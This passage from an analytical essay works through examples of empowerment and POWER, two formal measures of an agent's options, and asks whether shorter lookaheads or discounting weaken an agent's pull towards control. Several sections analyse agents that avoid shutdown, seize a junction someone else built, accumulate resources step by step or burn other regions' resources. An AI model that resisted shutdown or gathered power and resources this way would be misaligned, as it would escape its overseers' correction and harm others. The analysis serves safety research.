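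The gaps in the table compare the best and worst cells in the whole maze, but an agent inside it chooses between neighbouring cells. The difference in empowerment between neighbours also disappears at long horizons. From the worse of two neighbouring cells, the agent can use its first move to step to the better one, which leaves n − 1 moves. The worse cell therefore reaches at least as many cells in n moves as the better one does in n − 1, so the difference is at most what the last move adds to the better cell's empowerment. For example, if a tenth move raises the better cell's count from 70 to 77, the difference is at most log2(77/70), or 0.14 bits. In a finite maze, an extra move eventually reaches no new cells, and the difference is then zero.

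Salge and colleagues call the flat map at long lookaheads the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". In their comparison, the gods are so powerful and know so much that no situation stands out to them, and they can interact meaningfully only through weaker stand-ins. A very detailed sensor can also flatten the map. If the sensor also recorded every action the agent had taken, all 5^n sequences of n actions would lead to different readings, and every cell would have n × log2 5 bits of empowerment, or 23.2 bits at ten steps.

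Position can still matter when the empowerment map is flat. Suppose someone will tell the agent in the five-cell corridor which cell to go to, and each cell is equally likely. The trip takes 1.2 moves on average from the middle and 2 from the end, so an agent preparing for an unknown errand has a reason to wait in the middle. Four-step empowerment is the same in both places because it doesn't measure how soon the agent could arrive.

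Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, tested whether this kind of readiness helps. They trained agents in a gridworld with empowerment as the only reward, then trained them to reach particular goal cells. Their empowerment map was mostly flat at 32 steps. With REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm, the first stage helped agents learn the second task from less data. The benefit shrank when the lookahead was too short or too long. This is some evidence that seeking empowerment serves other goals, though the goals covered every cell of the grid, which favours a well-connected starting point. With PPO, a more advanced algorithm, the first stage brought no clear improvement.

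Their remedy for the flat map is discounted empowerment, which adds up the values at many lookaheads and gives less weight to the longer ones:

E_λ(s) = E_1(s) + λE_2(s) + λ²E_3(s) + …

The factor λ, set at 0.95, weights lookaheads rather than rewards, so it differs from the discount rate γ. Once the horizon is long enough that empowerment is the same in every state, each further term adds the same amount everywhere and leaves the pull unchanged. In the five-cell corridor, the middle then keeps an advantage of 1.58 bits over the end, however many more terms the sum includes. A designer using this version therefore could not remove the pull by making the horizon very long.

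### Losses that the agent can't undo

The argument about neighbouring cells assumes that the agent can step back. It can leave an ordinary cul-de-sac, so the cul-de-sac's score catches up with the rest of the maze as n grows. If one cul-de-sac is instead a pit with no way out, it has zero bits at every lookahead. The agent's incentive to avoid the pit is at most 2.32 bits at one step but 6.64 bits at 100 steps, although by then the agent is indifferent between all the other cells.

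Confinement works in a similar way, except at the shortest lookahead. Salge and colleagues point out that at one step, an agent locked in a room whose walls are one step away has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. If the room measures three cells by three and the agent stands in the middle, it can reach five cells in one move, just as it could outside. In two moves it can reach nine cells, against 13 in the field, a difference of 0.53 bits. In ten moves it can still reach only nine, against 221, a difference of 4.62 bits. A longer lookahead therefore gives the agent a stronger incentive to avoid the room, and on an endless field that incentive grows without limit.

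Death is the extreme case. Klyubin and colleagues note that if a predator eats the agent, all its actions have the same effect from then on, so its empowerment drops to zero. Salge and colleagues say that maximising empowerment therefore gives an agent a natural drive to avoid death. An artificial agent that is switched off for good also has zero empowerment. So the map at 100 steps would not be flat if something in the maze could go permanently wrong, as it can in most real environments.

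An agent may fail to avoid death even when death has a low empowerment score, and looking more steps ahead doesn't necessarily help. *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* (Anthony, 2017) describes a test in a game based on Pac-Man, where three ghosts hunt the player through a maze. The player chose sequences of moves by how much they contributed to its current empowerment. Raising the horizon n from one to four moves didn't help it survive longer, because being caught by a ghost counted as one more reachable state. Survival improved when Anthony added a second horizon, a rough estimate of how much the player could still do after the first n moves. The test doesn't cover an agent that compares the empowerment of the states it could enter next, which would have a direct reason to keep away from the ghosts.

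### Central places and what lies out of reach

Klyubin and colleagues compared their empowerment maps with each cell's average distance from all the others. Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a low average distance. This is a little surprising, because average distance depends on the whole maze, while ten-step empowerment depends only on the part within ten moves.

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv examined the link in 2008 using closeness centrality, a standard measure from the study of networks. A state's closeness centrality is the number of other states divided by the sum of its distances to them. In the five-cell corridor, the distances from the middle cell add up to 6 and those from an end cell add up to 10, so the middle cell has a centrality of 4/6, or 0.67, and an end cell has 4/10, or 0.40.

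Some arithmetic explains why the two measures should be related. A state that is three moves away is out of reach with zero, one or two moves, so it is out of reach at exactly three lookaheads. The sum of distances from s is therefore

(g − N_0) + (g − N_1) + (g − N_2) + …

where g is the number of states and N_n is the number within n moves of s. Empowerment at lookahead n is log2 N_n, so it depends on one term of this sum, while centrality depends on all of them. A place with many neighbours two moves away often has many at five moves too, and then one term is a good guide to the total. Nothing guarantees this, however. Discounted empowerment, which also combines many lookaheads, is a closer relative of centrality than any single map.

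In one of the 2008 experiments, the researchers built a network of 400,000 nodes, most with few links and a few with a great many. They started from three connected nodes and added the rest one at a time, joining each to three existing nodes and favouring those that already had many links. Empowerment and centrality were correlated, but more closely in some parts of the network than in others. At two steps, empowerment failed to distinguish the less central nodes from one another. At seven steps, it failed to distinguish the most central ones, because each could reach nearly the whole network. Anthony calls the first failure "blindness" and the second "boredom". A lookahead that works for the less central nodes may therefore be too long for the most central ones in the same network.

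In the other experiment, the agent could push a box around a grid. Wherever the box was more than n moves away, empowerment was constant, even though centrality still varied. N_n counts only states within n moves, so changing what lies n + 1 moves away would not affect it.

The correlation can also fail when an agent has plenty within reach. Anthony imagines dozens of boxes spaced evenly over the middle of a grid. The most central place is the middle of the whole group, but an agent that can reach only the nearest box would find many equally good places, one beside each box. Salge and colleagues say that no one has worked out, even partially, which worlds allow local empowerment to reflect global properties. They suspect that the world has to be fairly uniform. The correlation is therefore weak support for using a short lookahead to judge an agent's long-term position, especially if the environment's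 most important feature is rare.

### Reaching further with fewer sequences

Raising n takes more distant states into account, but with five actions, each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by five. This is hardly a problem in the maze, because sequences that end in the same cell are interchangeable. A program can keep one route to each cell and extend only those, so it never has to store more than 100 routes. Anthony reports that with this shortcut, the amount of computation usually grows in proportion to the number of states. The shortcut is less useful when the world has too many states to list, or when noise gives each sequence its own spread of possible results, so that few sequences are exact duplicates.

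In *Impoverished Empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv reach longer horizons by discarding most action sequences. Their agent moves in a grid with four actions and no option to wait. The method first examines all 1,024 sequences of five moves, sorts them into 16 groups with similar results, and keeps one from each group. It then tries all 1,024 continuations from each of the 16 end points, again keeps 16, and repeats this step once more. Reaching a horizon of 15 moves this way requires examining 1,024 + 16,384 + 16,384 = 33,792 five-move sequences, whereas a full search would examine more than a billion 15-move sequences.

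A sequence adds little value if many others end in the same cell, so the method favours cells that are hard to reach. In a six-move test that kept four of 4,096 sequences, each of the four typically ended in a cell that no other sequence reached. Such cells tend to be in remote corners, so the selection leaves out central places. A little noise improved the selection. When each action had a 5 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, the method tended to choose one sequence leading into each of four rooms, because distant end points are harder to confuse.

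The method also gives up part of empowerment's purpose. Anthony and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer scores how desirable a state is and only identifies promising courses of action. It therefore doesn't produce a map showing which states would attract an agent. The empowerment value also becomes hard to interpret. Sixteen sequences can carry at most 4 bits, less than the 5.93 bits of an agent that looks five steps ahead on an open grid, even though the sequences extend three times as far.

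### When cost sets the lookahead

Researchers often choose n by trial and error, within the limits of their computing power. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, say that they "informally determined the minimum time horizon" needed for the effect they wanted in each experiment. Their simulations sometimes used time steps as short as 0.01, so even half a unit of time took 50 actions, and the number of action sequences could make a longer lookahead impractical to compute. For an unknown world, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) similarly recommend starting with the smallest n and raising it until differences between states appear.

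Both rules are sensible ways to get an agent to do something, but they stop at a lookahead where the agent has a pull to follow, so a low n chosen this way doesn't show that the pull is weak. In the maze, the gap between the best and worst cells is wider at two and five steps than at ten. A designer who cut n from ten to five would reduce the number of sequences by a factor of 3,125 and widen the gap by 0.15 bits. Cutting n to one would narrow it by 0.59 bits. A lookahead that depends on the computing budget will also change when computing gets cheaper or someone finds a better algorithm, whether or not anyone has reconsidered its effect on safety.

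A designer who wanted to limit the pull towards control would have to compare maps at several lookaheads and include states for the losses that matter, such as confinement and shutdown. A short lookahead can remove an agent's preference for avoiding confinement without removing its preference for avoiding shutdown. At a lookahead of one, an agent that maximises empowerment is indifferent between an open field and the middle of the locked three-by-three room, but still prefers either to being switched off, by 2.32 bits.

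## A resource that pays off only after several steps

In the maze, every route is open from the start, and the agent only has to choose where to stand. But agents usually have to spend time acquiring resources. Someone who builds a factory has few new options for a while and many afterwards. If a shorter horizon weakens the pull towards control in any setting, it should do so when resources take time to pay off.

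### Take or build

In this constructed example, an agent chooses once between two actions, "take" and "build". "Take" leads in one step to a junction with two rooms. "Build" leads down a corridor without side doors and, after five steps, to a junction with eight rooms. The agent can't stop in the corridor or at either junction, and once it enters a room it stays there permanently. Its sensor reports where it is.

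One step after taking, the agent is at the small junction and has 1 bit of empowerment at every lookahead. One step after building, it is in the corridor, four steps from the large junction and five from any room. Its empowerment there is 0 bits at lookaheads below five and 3 bits (log2 8) at five or more. An agent that chooses the position with more empowerment therefore takes when the lookahead n is 4 and builds when it is 5.

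Cutting the lookahead from five steps to four stops the investment completely. With five steps, three rooms at the end of the corridor would be enough to make the agent invest, but with four, even a million rooms wouldn't change its choice. The agent still has a preference, because the shorter lookahead replaces its 2-bit pull towards building with a 1-bit pull towards taking.

The result is different if the alternative to building is a dead end. Suppose the agent faces shutdown, and the corridor is a slow way of preventing it. At lookaheads below five, both paths have 0 bits and the agent is indifferent. At five or more, it has a pull of 3 bits towards preventing the shutdown. A short lookahead removes the incentive here, but only because prevention is slow. If the agent could reach the small junction in one step, it would have a pull of 1 bit towards doing so at n = 1.

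Time-lagged empowerment, where the agent acts once and then waits, never favours building. In the corridor the agent has only one possible next action, so its empowerment is 0 bits at every lag. At the small junction, the next action permanently determines which room the agent ends up in, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every lag. A longer lag therefore can't replace a longer lookahead when the agent's real choice comes several actions later.

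### What waiting costs under POWER

POWER, the average over many reward functions of how well an agent could do from a state, has no sudden cut-off of this kind. An early version of the paper by Turner and colleagues gives a rule for delays. If the agent must take ℓ steps without any choice, and rewards average 1/2, then

POWER at the start = (1 − γ^ℓ) × 1/2 + γ^ℓ × POWER at the end.

The agent has no control over the steps on the way, so they contribute only the average reward. From the first cell of the corridor, it takes four such steps to the large junction, which has a POWER of 8/9 with uniform random rewards. The two positions therefore have

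POWER(take) = 2/3

POWER(build) = 1/2 + (7/18)γ^4

These are equal when γ^4 = 3/7, so the reversal happens at a γ of about 0.81. More rooms would lower that threshold, but not below about 0.76. Rewards can't exceed 1, so even with unlimited rooms, building has a POWER of 1/2 + γ^4/2, which is more than 2/3 only if γ is above about 0.76. If the agent is less patient than that, adding rooms can't give building the higher POWER.

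| γ | POWER(build) with eight rooms | Rooms needed for building to have more POWER | Reward functions for which building is better, with eight rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.59 | no number is enough | 39% |
| 0.80 | 0.66 | 10 | 45% |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 4 | 58% |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 3 | 77% |

The last column describes agents that pursue a goal as well as possible, counting rewards in the corridor, at the junctions and in the rooms. As γ approaches 1, the share rises to 80 per cent, because eight of the ten rooms lie at the end of the corridor. As agents become less patient, the share falls, but only to 50 per cent when γ is close to 0. Such an agent cares only about the next cell, and either cell is equally likely to have the higher reward.

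These figures depend heavily on the rewards being spread over every cell. Suppose instead that each agent values only being in one particular room, with all ten rooms equally likely. Then eight agents in ten build at every γ above zero, because even an impatient agent prefers a distant reward to none. POWER computed from these goals is 0.2 for taking and 0.8 × γ^4 for building, so taking scores higher when γ is below 0.71. Building scores lower there because the agents who build heavily discount their reward, but they still build. A designer who relied on POWER would wrongly conclude that a γ of 0.5 had discouraged the investment.

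Turner and colleagues give an example where POWER fails in a similar way with rewards on every state. When high rewards are more common than low ones and γ is 0.12, the best path for about 91 per cent of reward functions goes through a state with no further choices, although the alternative leaves the agent a choice and so has more POWER.

When the alternative to building is a dead end, which has a POWER of 1/2, building has more POWER at every γ above zero, however long the delay. Its lead shrinks from 0.26 at γ = 0.9 to 0.02 at γ = 0.5. In the same early version, Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will be shut down unless it prevents this. The counting argument against accepting shutdown still applies to a sufficiently patient agent, "no matter how complex the preventative action". The result holds only as γ approaches 1, where any finite delay becomes negligible, so it doesn't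 show how patient an agent has to be before it will carry out a plan that takes a thousand steps.

### When a different discount rate changes the choice

The early version also identifies when γ affects behaviour. In a deterministic world, the best action can depend on γ for some reward function only if the agent can face a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. An agent that can stay put or move from any room to any other in one step never faces this choice. It should go straight to the best room whatever the value of γ, so making it less patient doesn't change its best action.

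Where the choice does exist, no γ below 1 makes an agent patient enough for every goal. An agent might choose between a room that yields r < 1 at every step, starting now, and a room that yields 1 at every step, starting one step later. It prefers the first room, which is worse in the long run, whenever r is above γ. With γ = 0.99, it chooses the first room if r = 0.995, but with γ above 0.995 it would choose the second.

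The choice can also change more than once as γ rises. Turner and colleagues prove that, for a given reward function, the ranking of two courses of action can reverse at most 2N − 1 times in a world with N states. The take-or-build world can produce two reversals. Suppose the first corridor cell has a reward of 0.5, the rest of the corridor and the large junction 0, and the best of the eight rooms 1. The small junction has a reward of 0.4 and its better room 0.6. The best choice is then to build at γ = 0.9, take at γ = 0.5, and build again at γ = 0.01. At γ = 0.01 the agent enters the corridor for the reward in its first cell, but it still ends up at the large junction. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 would therefore keep the agent away from the resource, but lowering it to 0.01 would not.

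In grid experiments, the discount rate changes how POWER is distributed across a larger world. Each cell's POWER is calculated by averaging over random reward functions, using the best policy for each one. In a small maze at γ = 0.01, junctions have the most POWER, corridors less and dead ends least, and junctions differ little from one another. At γ = 0.99, the highest values cluster in a few cells near the middle of the maze. For example, two junctions with the same number of exits have about the same POWER at γ = 0.01, but at γ = 0.99 the map shows clearly more POWER at the more central one. That junction is within seven steps of every cell, while the other is at least ten steps from the far corner. The pattern is the same on a larger grid of 220 cells.

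The colours run from the lowest to the highest value on each map, so they don't show how small the differences become for far-sighted agents. By the bound on neighbouring states that can reach each other, one step in such a maze changes POWER by at most about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. With γ near 0, a dead end has a POWER of 0.67, a corridor 0.75 and a three-way junction 0.80, so leaving a dead end for a corridor gains 0.08. Fewer places stand out on the far-sighted agent's map, but the agent loses very little by being elsewhere, so the map isn't evidence of a stronger pull towards them. In the take-or-build world, by contrast, the agent can't go back, and the gap between the two positions grows to 0.22 as γ approaches 1.

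### Planning far ahead with a lookahead of one

Even if the measure looks only a short way ahead at each moment, the agent can plan much further ahead to get a high score. Suppose the agent in the example could stay at either junction for as long as it likes. At the small junction it can now reach three places in one step, so its empowerment is log2 3, or 1.58 bits. At the large one it can reach nine, so its empowerment is log2 9, or 3.17 bits, exactly twice as much. Corridor cells still have zero empowerment.

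An agent that only compares the one-step empowerment of the two positions it could enter next will choose taking, which gives 1.58 bits, over building, which gives none. Suppose instead that the agent adds up one-step empowerment over its whole future, multiplying by a discount factor β for each step of delay. Taking gives a total of 1.58/(1 − β). Building gives nothing for four steps and then twice as much per step, for a total of 3.17β^4/(1 − β). Building is better when β^4 exceeds 1/2, which happens when β is above about 0.84. At β = 0.9, the totals are 15.8 bits for taking and 20.8 for building, so the agent makes a five-step investment even though it still computes empowerment with a lookahead of one step.

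In *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019) develop an objective of this kind. The agent maximises a discounted sum in which each step contributes a weighted mixture of reward and one-step empowerment. They prove that every state has a unique value under this objective, which an agent can find by repeatedly updating its estimates. As the discount factor approaches zero, the empowerment part reduces to ordinary one-step empowerment.

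Leibfried and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld. With no weight on reward, cells from which the agent could reach many others had the highest values, and cells near corners and dead ends had the lowest. They present this as an advantage, since the method keeps the original idea of empowerment without searching through long action sequences. This also means a designer can't infer from a one-step lookahead that an agent is short-sighted.

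One version of Leibfried and colleagues' objective rewards only the information that the agent's actual moves carry. The agent can't earn this reward by waiting at a junction. It has to vary its moves, which in the example would sooner or later take it into a room for good. In tests on simulated robots, adding empowerment to the reward improved early learning in some tasks but didn't always help a strong existing algorithm. They point out that empowerment and the task's own reward can conflict, because a task may reward states with little empowerment.

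This sum differs from the discounted empowerment of Schneider and colleagues, which adds up empowerment over lookaheads of different lengths at a single state. Their version also favours building if it weights the longer lookaheads heavily enough. With their factor of 0.95 and the original rule that the agent can't stop, building scores 2.4 times as much as taking. But only the sum of one-step empowerment along the way separates the two worlds with black and red states, because the agent has a second choice in the free world and none in the restricted one.

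### Quick payoffs and gradual ones

Shortening the horizon does not make a resource that pays off at once less attractive. Consider an agent with a third action, "seize", which brings it to a finished junction with eight rooms in a single step. At n = 1 that position has 3 bits against 1 bit for taking, and a longer horizon leaves the comparison unchanged. Seizing also has more POWER than taking at every γ (0.89 against 0.67). If somebody else built the junction and was relying on it, neither measure includes their loss. At n = 5 the agent is indifferent between building its own junction and seizing one, because both score 3 bits. Shortening the horizon to n = 4 makes it prefer to seize, because seizing still scores 3 bits and building scores 0.

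A resource that takes several steps to reach can also attract a short-sighted agent if each step increases the agent's empowerment a little. Suppose the four corridor cells before the large junction have two, three, four and five side rooms. Counting the way forward, the agent can reach three places from the first cell, then four, five and six, and finally the eight rooms. An agent with a lookahead of one prefers the first cell to the small junction, and from each cell it prefers the next one to any side room. It completes all five steps without looking beyond the next choice. A stretch without improvement stops a short-sighted agent if it is longer than the agent's lookahead, and the total number of steps matters much less. Many real resources, such as money, grow in small steps, so a short lookahead is weak protection against an agent that accumulates them.

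### A model in which delay costs nothing

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's resource model has no discounting. At each step the agent assigns resources to regions of the universe, and its actions there may use them up or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region, so a resource that becomes useful only after a thousand steps is worth as much as one that is useful immediately. In the take-or-build world, such an agent would build whenever its favourite room was one of the eight. Thorstad's restatement of the model instead adds up utility over all time steps, so delay would reduce the agent's total.

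Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems concern a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that returns whatever resources it borrows and at some point produces extra. The first theorem shows only that if an agent doesn't care about a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its best plans, at least one best plan extracts resources from the region. If the surplus also allows a better result elsewhere, every best plan extracts resources from the region. A further theorem extends this to an agent that does care about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to the agent.

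Their example of a cheap lunch is making solar panels, which uses energy at first and returns it later. The formal definition is stricter, because it requires every step to return the resources assigned to it, so a panel that drained the agent's energy for a year before returning it wouldn't qualify. The theorems therefore cover resources that take a long time to arrive, like the large junction, but not investments that leave the agent with fewer resources in the meantime.

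In the Bit Universe, a worked example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and leaves the bit permanently disordered. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and it may weight some regions more than others.

An example with two regions of four bits each shows how the theorems apply. The agent's own region is all 0s, and each 1 there is worth 1. The other region is all 1s, and each is worth w. If the agent leaves the other region alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to change the remaining two, for a total of 2 + 4w. If it burns the whole of the other region, it can change all four of its own bits, for a total of 4. So it burns the other region whenever w is below 1/2, even though it values the bits there.

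Discounting would not protect an indifferent agent's neighbours here, because a burnt bit supplies energy for the very next step. If the agent counted the state of the universe at every step and discounted later ones, it would still burn a region it cared nothing about, for any γ above zero, as long as it had 0s of its own to change.

A similar point applies to the paper's real resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds roughly 100 million joules of chemical energy, or ten days of sunlight. An agent that discounted by a factor of 0.9 per day would value all future sunlight on that land at about 100 million joules, the same as the energy in the living matter. An agent that discounted more steeply would have more reason to burn the living matter than to wait for sunlight.

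Thorstad objects that the designers choose the weights in the Bit Universe, so they could give the human region a high weight and resources would flow into it. Other simple changes might also prevent catastrophic trade-offs, such as limiting how much utility the agent can gain or making it averse to risk. This is a good reply to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's claim that such an agent would strip the human region of resources. It is less effective against their claim that the agent wouldn't leave the region alone even if it cared about it. The agent ends up with at most one 0 in any region with a positive weight, however high, so inhabitants who liked a pattern of 0s and 1s would lose it. A high weight helps them only if the agent values the same things they do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that is unlikely, but as Thorstad says, the theorems don't establish it.

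Tarsney objects more generally that the model's detailed rules about regions and resources limit its support for a claim about a wide range of situations. But the rules separate resources from the actions they allow, which neither empowerment nor POWER does.

### Owning resources and having options

Owning more doesn't always mean being able to do more. A second key to the same door opens nothing new. A full store of food adds no options in a world without shortages, though it may matter a lot in one with sudden shocks. Some possessions even take options away, as when a heavy load keeps its owner from using a narrow path. Benson-Tilsen and Soares rule out this last case by assumption. Tarsney likewise counts money, energy or computing power as power in the strongest sense only if it makes the agent better at achieving any end, and admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

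Other resources make the same options available sooner. Suppose a cart gets the agent to the large junction in two steps instead of five. At γ = 0.9, the agent's POWER one step after choosing to build rises from 0.76 to 0.85. Its empowerment rises from 0 to 3 bits at lookaheads of two to four. The cart doesn't change empowerment at a lookahead of one, when the rooms are out of reach either way, or at five or more, when the agent can reach all eight without it. An observer using a long lookahead would therefore miss the cart's benefit, just as the flat map of the maze doesn't show how soon an agent could arrive.

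Using a resource often means giving up options, as the agent heading for the seventh room did when it left the hall. Turner and colleagues compare such a policy to a consumer who earns money to spend it.

Having a resource also differs from being able to get it. The early version contains a theorem that, as γ approaches 1, an agent never gains POWER by moving if it can stay where it is, because it could already reach everything it can reach after moving. Building a factory brings its products nearer, but this adds to POWER only if the agent discounts for delay. The theorem is in some tension with the conjecture by Turner and colleagues that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources. By itself, the theorem gives such an agent a reason to keep its access to resources, which may not require collecting any.

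The take-or-build world shows the difference if the agent can also wait at the start. With γ near 1, waiting has a POWER of 11/12, because the agent could still settle in any of the ten rooms or remain where it is, while building has a POWER of 8/9. Empowerment is also higher for waiting than for building at every lookahead. With six steps, an agent at the start could end up in any of 17 places, which gives 4.09 bits, compared with 3 bits after the first step of building. An agent that maximises either measure would wait at the start for ever and own nothing. A very patient agent with a randomly chosen goal would leave in ten cases out of eleven and build in eight of those ten.

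## Worlds that change or cannot be fully seen

In the take-or-build world, an option stays open until the agent gives it up, and the agent always knows where it is. In most real settings, weather, rivals and breakdowns undo what an agent has done, and its sensors miss much of what it affects.

### A switch that nature keeps flipping

Suppose an agent can set a switch to up or down, and the switch then flips at random with probability 0.1 at every step. A sensor reports the switch's position. If the agent acts once, the reading one step later matches the agent's choice nine times in ten and carries 0.53 bits of information about the action. After five steps, the switch is in the position the agent didn't choose if it has flipped an odd number of times, which has probability (1 − 0.8^5)/2, or 0.34. The reading then carries only 0.08 bits.

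A lookahead of five gives a different result because the agent sets the switch five times and the sensor takes its reading one step after the last setting. That setting overrides everything before it, so five-step empowerment is 0.53 bits, the same as at every other lookahead. Only changing the lag shows how fast the agent's influence fades.

Suppose an agent's goal is to have the switch up at step 100. In a world without flips, it can set the switch once and then shut down. With flips, setting the switch early leaves it up only about half the time, while an agent still running at step 99 can succeed nine times in ten. An unstable world therefore gives the agent an extra reason to keep running.

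The last action restores the 0.53 bits only because it works whatever position the switch is in. Suppose the agent instead has a button that reverses the switch, and must decide in advance whether to press it at each of the five steps. Nature's earlier flips then also affect the result of the last press, and five-step empowerment falls to 0.08 bits. An agent that could look at the switch before its last choice would get the 0.53 bits back.

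Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, notes that researchers have generalised empowerment by varying the lengths of the action and observation sequences and the interval between them. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines a very flexible version with separate time windows for actions and observations, which can differ in length and starting point.

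Their measure also leaves out what earlier readings already revealed. If the agent sets the switch once and then waits, the first reading scores 0.53 bits. The fifth scores zero because, once the fourth reading is known, the original setting adds no information about the fifth. With five settings and all five readings, the score is 2.65 bits. The original five-step measure gives 0.53 bits because it uses only the last reading, so it isn't quite the special case that Abel and colleagues take it to be.

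### Control at the expense of learning

Abel and colleagues pair empowerment with plasticity, which measures how much an agent's observations influence its actions. They prove that the sum of the two over the same pair of windows can't exceed a limit set by the length of the windows and the number of possible actions and observations.

Their example is a mouse in a corridor of rooms numbered from 0 to n, each with a light and a lever. In room i, the lever works with probability i/n, and otherwise a coin toss decides whether the light is on. If the lever has an "on" and an "off" position, the mouse has 0 bits of control over the light in room 0, 0.19 bits halfway along and 1 bit in room n, so an empowerment maximiser would go to room n. If the coin's bias drifts over time, the mouse can track the drift in room 0 but learns nothing about it in room n.

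The mouse loses nothing by its ignorance here, because the coin has no effect on room n. It would lose something if the same drift were later going to break the lever. The limit applies only within one pair of windows, so an agent could still spend some time learning and some time in control.

### A store against shocks

Suppose an agent can stay in its village or move to any of seven others in one step, and its sensor reports where it is. At each step, a cold spell comes with probability q = 0.1. A cold spell doesn't affect an agent with a store of food, but an agent without one must retreat to a remote camp, which it can't reach in any other way and can never leave.

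If no cold spell comes, the agent's last move determines the reading, which carries log2 8, or 3 bits. If one does come, the sensor of an agent without a store reports the camp whatever the agent tried to do, so the reading carries nothing. With k villages, therefore,

E_n without a store = (1 − q)^n × log2 k

E_n with a store = log2 k

The store is worth 0.3 bits at a lookahead of one and 1.95 bits at ten, assuming it never runs out. If it instead consists of portions that each cover one cold spell, the first portion helps only when there is exactly one cold spell, and the second only when there are exactly two.

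| Lookahead | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment without a store | 2.70 bits | 1.77 | 1.05 | 0.02 |
| Added by a store that never runs out | 0.30 | 1.23 | 1.95 | 2.98 |
| Added by the first portion | 0.30 | 0.98 | 1.16 | 0.09 |
| Added by the second portion | 0 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

A lookahead of n steps can include at most n cold spells, so it gives the agent no reason to hold more than n portions. With a lookahead of one, the agent has no use for a second portion. With a lookahead of 50, it should expect about five cold spells, so one portion is nearly worthless by itself and the agent has more reason to collect many. Shortening the horizon therefore gives the agent less reason to seek this resource and limits how much of it the agent would hoard.

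POWER gives a similar result. With uniform random rewards, the best of the eight villages has an average reward of 8/9, and the camp has an average reward of 1/2. A store that never runs out is worth 0.04 when γ is close to 0, 0.20 at γ = 0.9 and 0.36 at γ = 0.99.

Now suppose that carrying the store makes two of the eight villages too hard to reach. With the store, the agent then has log2 6, or 2.58 bits. Without it, the agent has 2.70 bits at a lookahead of one and 2.43 at a lookahead of two, so it takes the store at two but not at one.

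The larger figures in the table also depend on the agent having only one chance to get a store. If it can pick one up at any time by spending a single step, it risks only one cold spell. At every lookahead, its empowerment is then 2.70 bits without a store, and already having one adds 0.3 bits. Similarly, an agent in the maze that could step to a better cell gained little from already being there.

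### When the agent's model leaves out the shocks

An agent that computes its own empowerment has to use its model of the world, and Salge and colleagues point out that a poor model can skew the result. Suppose the world is stationary in the model, so any village within reach today will stay within reach. Then q is zero in the model, and the agent calculates 3 bits with or without the store. The store is worth nothing to this agent however far it looks ahead, because the model leaves out the risk. An observer who knows about the cold spells would still value the store at 1.95 bits over ten steps.

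A constant risk is also a stationary rule, and an agent whose model includes that rule values the store correctly. But the rule can be hard to learn. With a true risk of 0.1 per step, 12 per cent of agents would see no cold spell in their first 20 steps. The risk may also change with the seasons, so a model that was right all summer can be wrong in winter.

Developers who tested an agent only in calm conditions might conclude that it has no tendency to hoard. But it could begin to hoard after a few shocks corrected its model, even if its objective and lookahead stayed the same.

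A change of surroundings can also lead an agent to hoard for different reasons. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to seek the keys for their own sake. In places with plenty of keys, it collected keys instead of opening chests. Thorstad doubts that systems with much broader training would make this kind of mistake, and this agent was very simple. But neither empowerment nor POWER would have predicted the hoarding, since the spare keys did not let the agent open any more chests.

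### Influence that the agent can't sense

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv tested how the sensor affects empowerment by placing a box in the middle of a grid. They gave the agent the usual five actions and mapped its five-step empowerment in four versions of the world. The agent could push the box in two versions, and the box was fixed in the other two. The sensor reported either the agent's position or the positions of both the agent and the box.

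When the agent could push the box but not sense it, Klyubin and colleagues found the same empowerment in every cell, as if the box didn't exist. When the agent could also sense the box, empowerment was higher near it, because two paths to the same cell could leave the box in different places. A fixed box blocked the agent's path and lowered empowerment nearby, whether or not the agent could sense it.

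An endless corridor shows where the extra bits come from. The agent starts just to the left of a box it can push, and at each step it can move left, move right or stay. After two steps it can be in any of five positions, which gives 2.32 bits. If it can also sense the box, there are six outcomes, or 2.58 bits, because the agent can end where it started either with the box untouched or with the box pushed one cell. If the box is fixed, there are only three outcomes, or 1.58 bits, whether or not the agent can sense the box.

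The better sensor adds 0.26 bits at a lookahead of two and 0.51 at three. As Salge and colleagues put it, the agent can now discriminate between states of the world that were there all along. It hasn't become stronger or acquired anything. At a lookahead of one, the better sensor adds nothing, because after a single move the agent's own position already shows whether it pushed the box.

In another experiment, Klyubin and colleagues used simulated evolution to design an agent's sensors. The agent lived on an endless grid with a marker substance that was most concentrated at the centre. Its sensors could be placed anywhere around it, and its reading was which of them detected the most marker. Fitness was four-step empowerment minus a small penalty for each sensor. Agents that started a moderate distance from the centre evolved a cluster of sensors roughly where the centre lay. For agents that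 started farther out, the sensors worked more like a compass, giving only a direction. The agent could reach 41 cells in four moves, so no arrangement of sensors could give it more than 5.36 bits of empowerment. Evolution raised empowerment up to that limit without changing the world or what the agent could do in it.

So limiting an agent's possessions might not limit its empowerment. Schneider and colleagues note that an agent can raise its empowerment by moving to better states or by changing itself or its environment, although their agents could only move. An empowerment maximiser that could install cameras would have a reason to install them wherever its actions already had effects.

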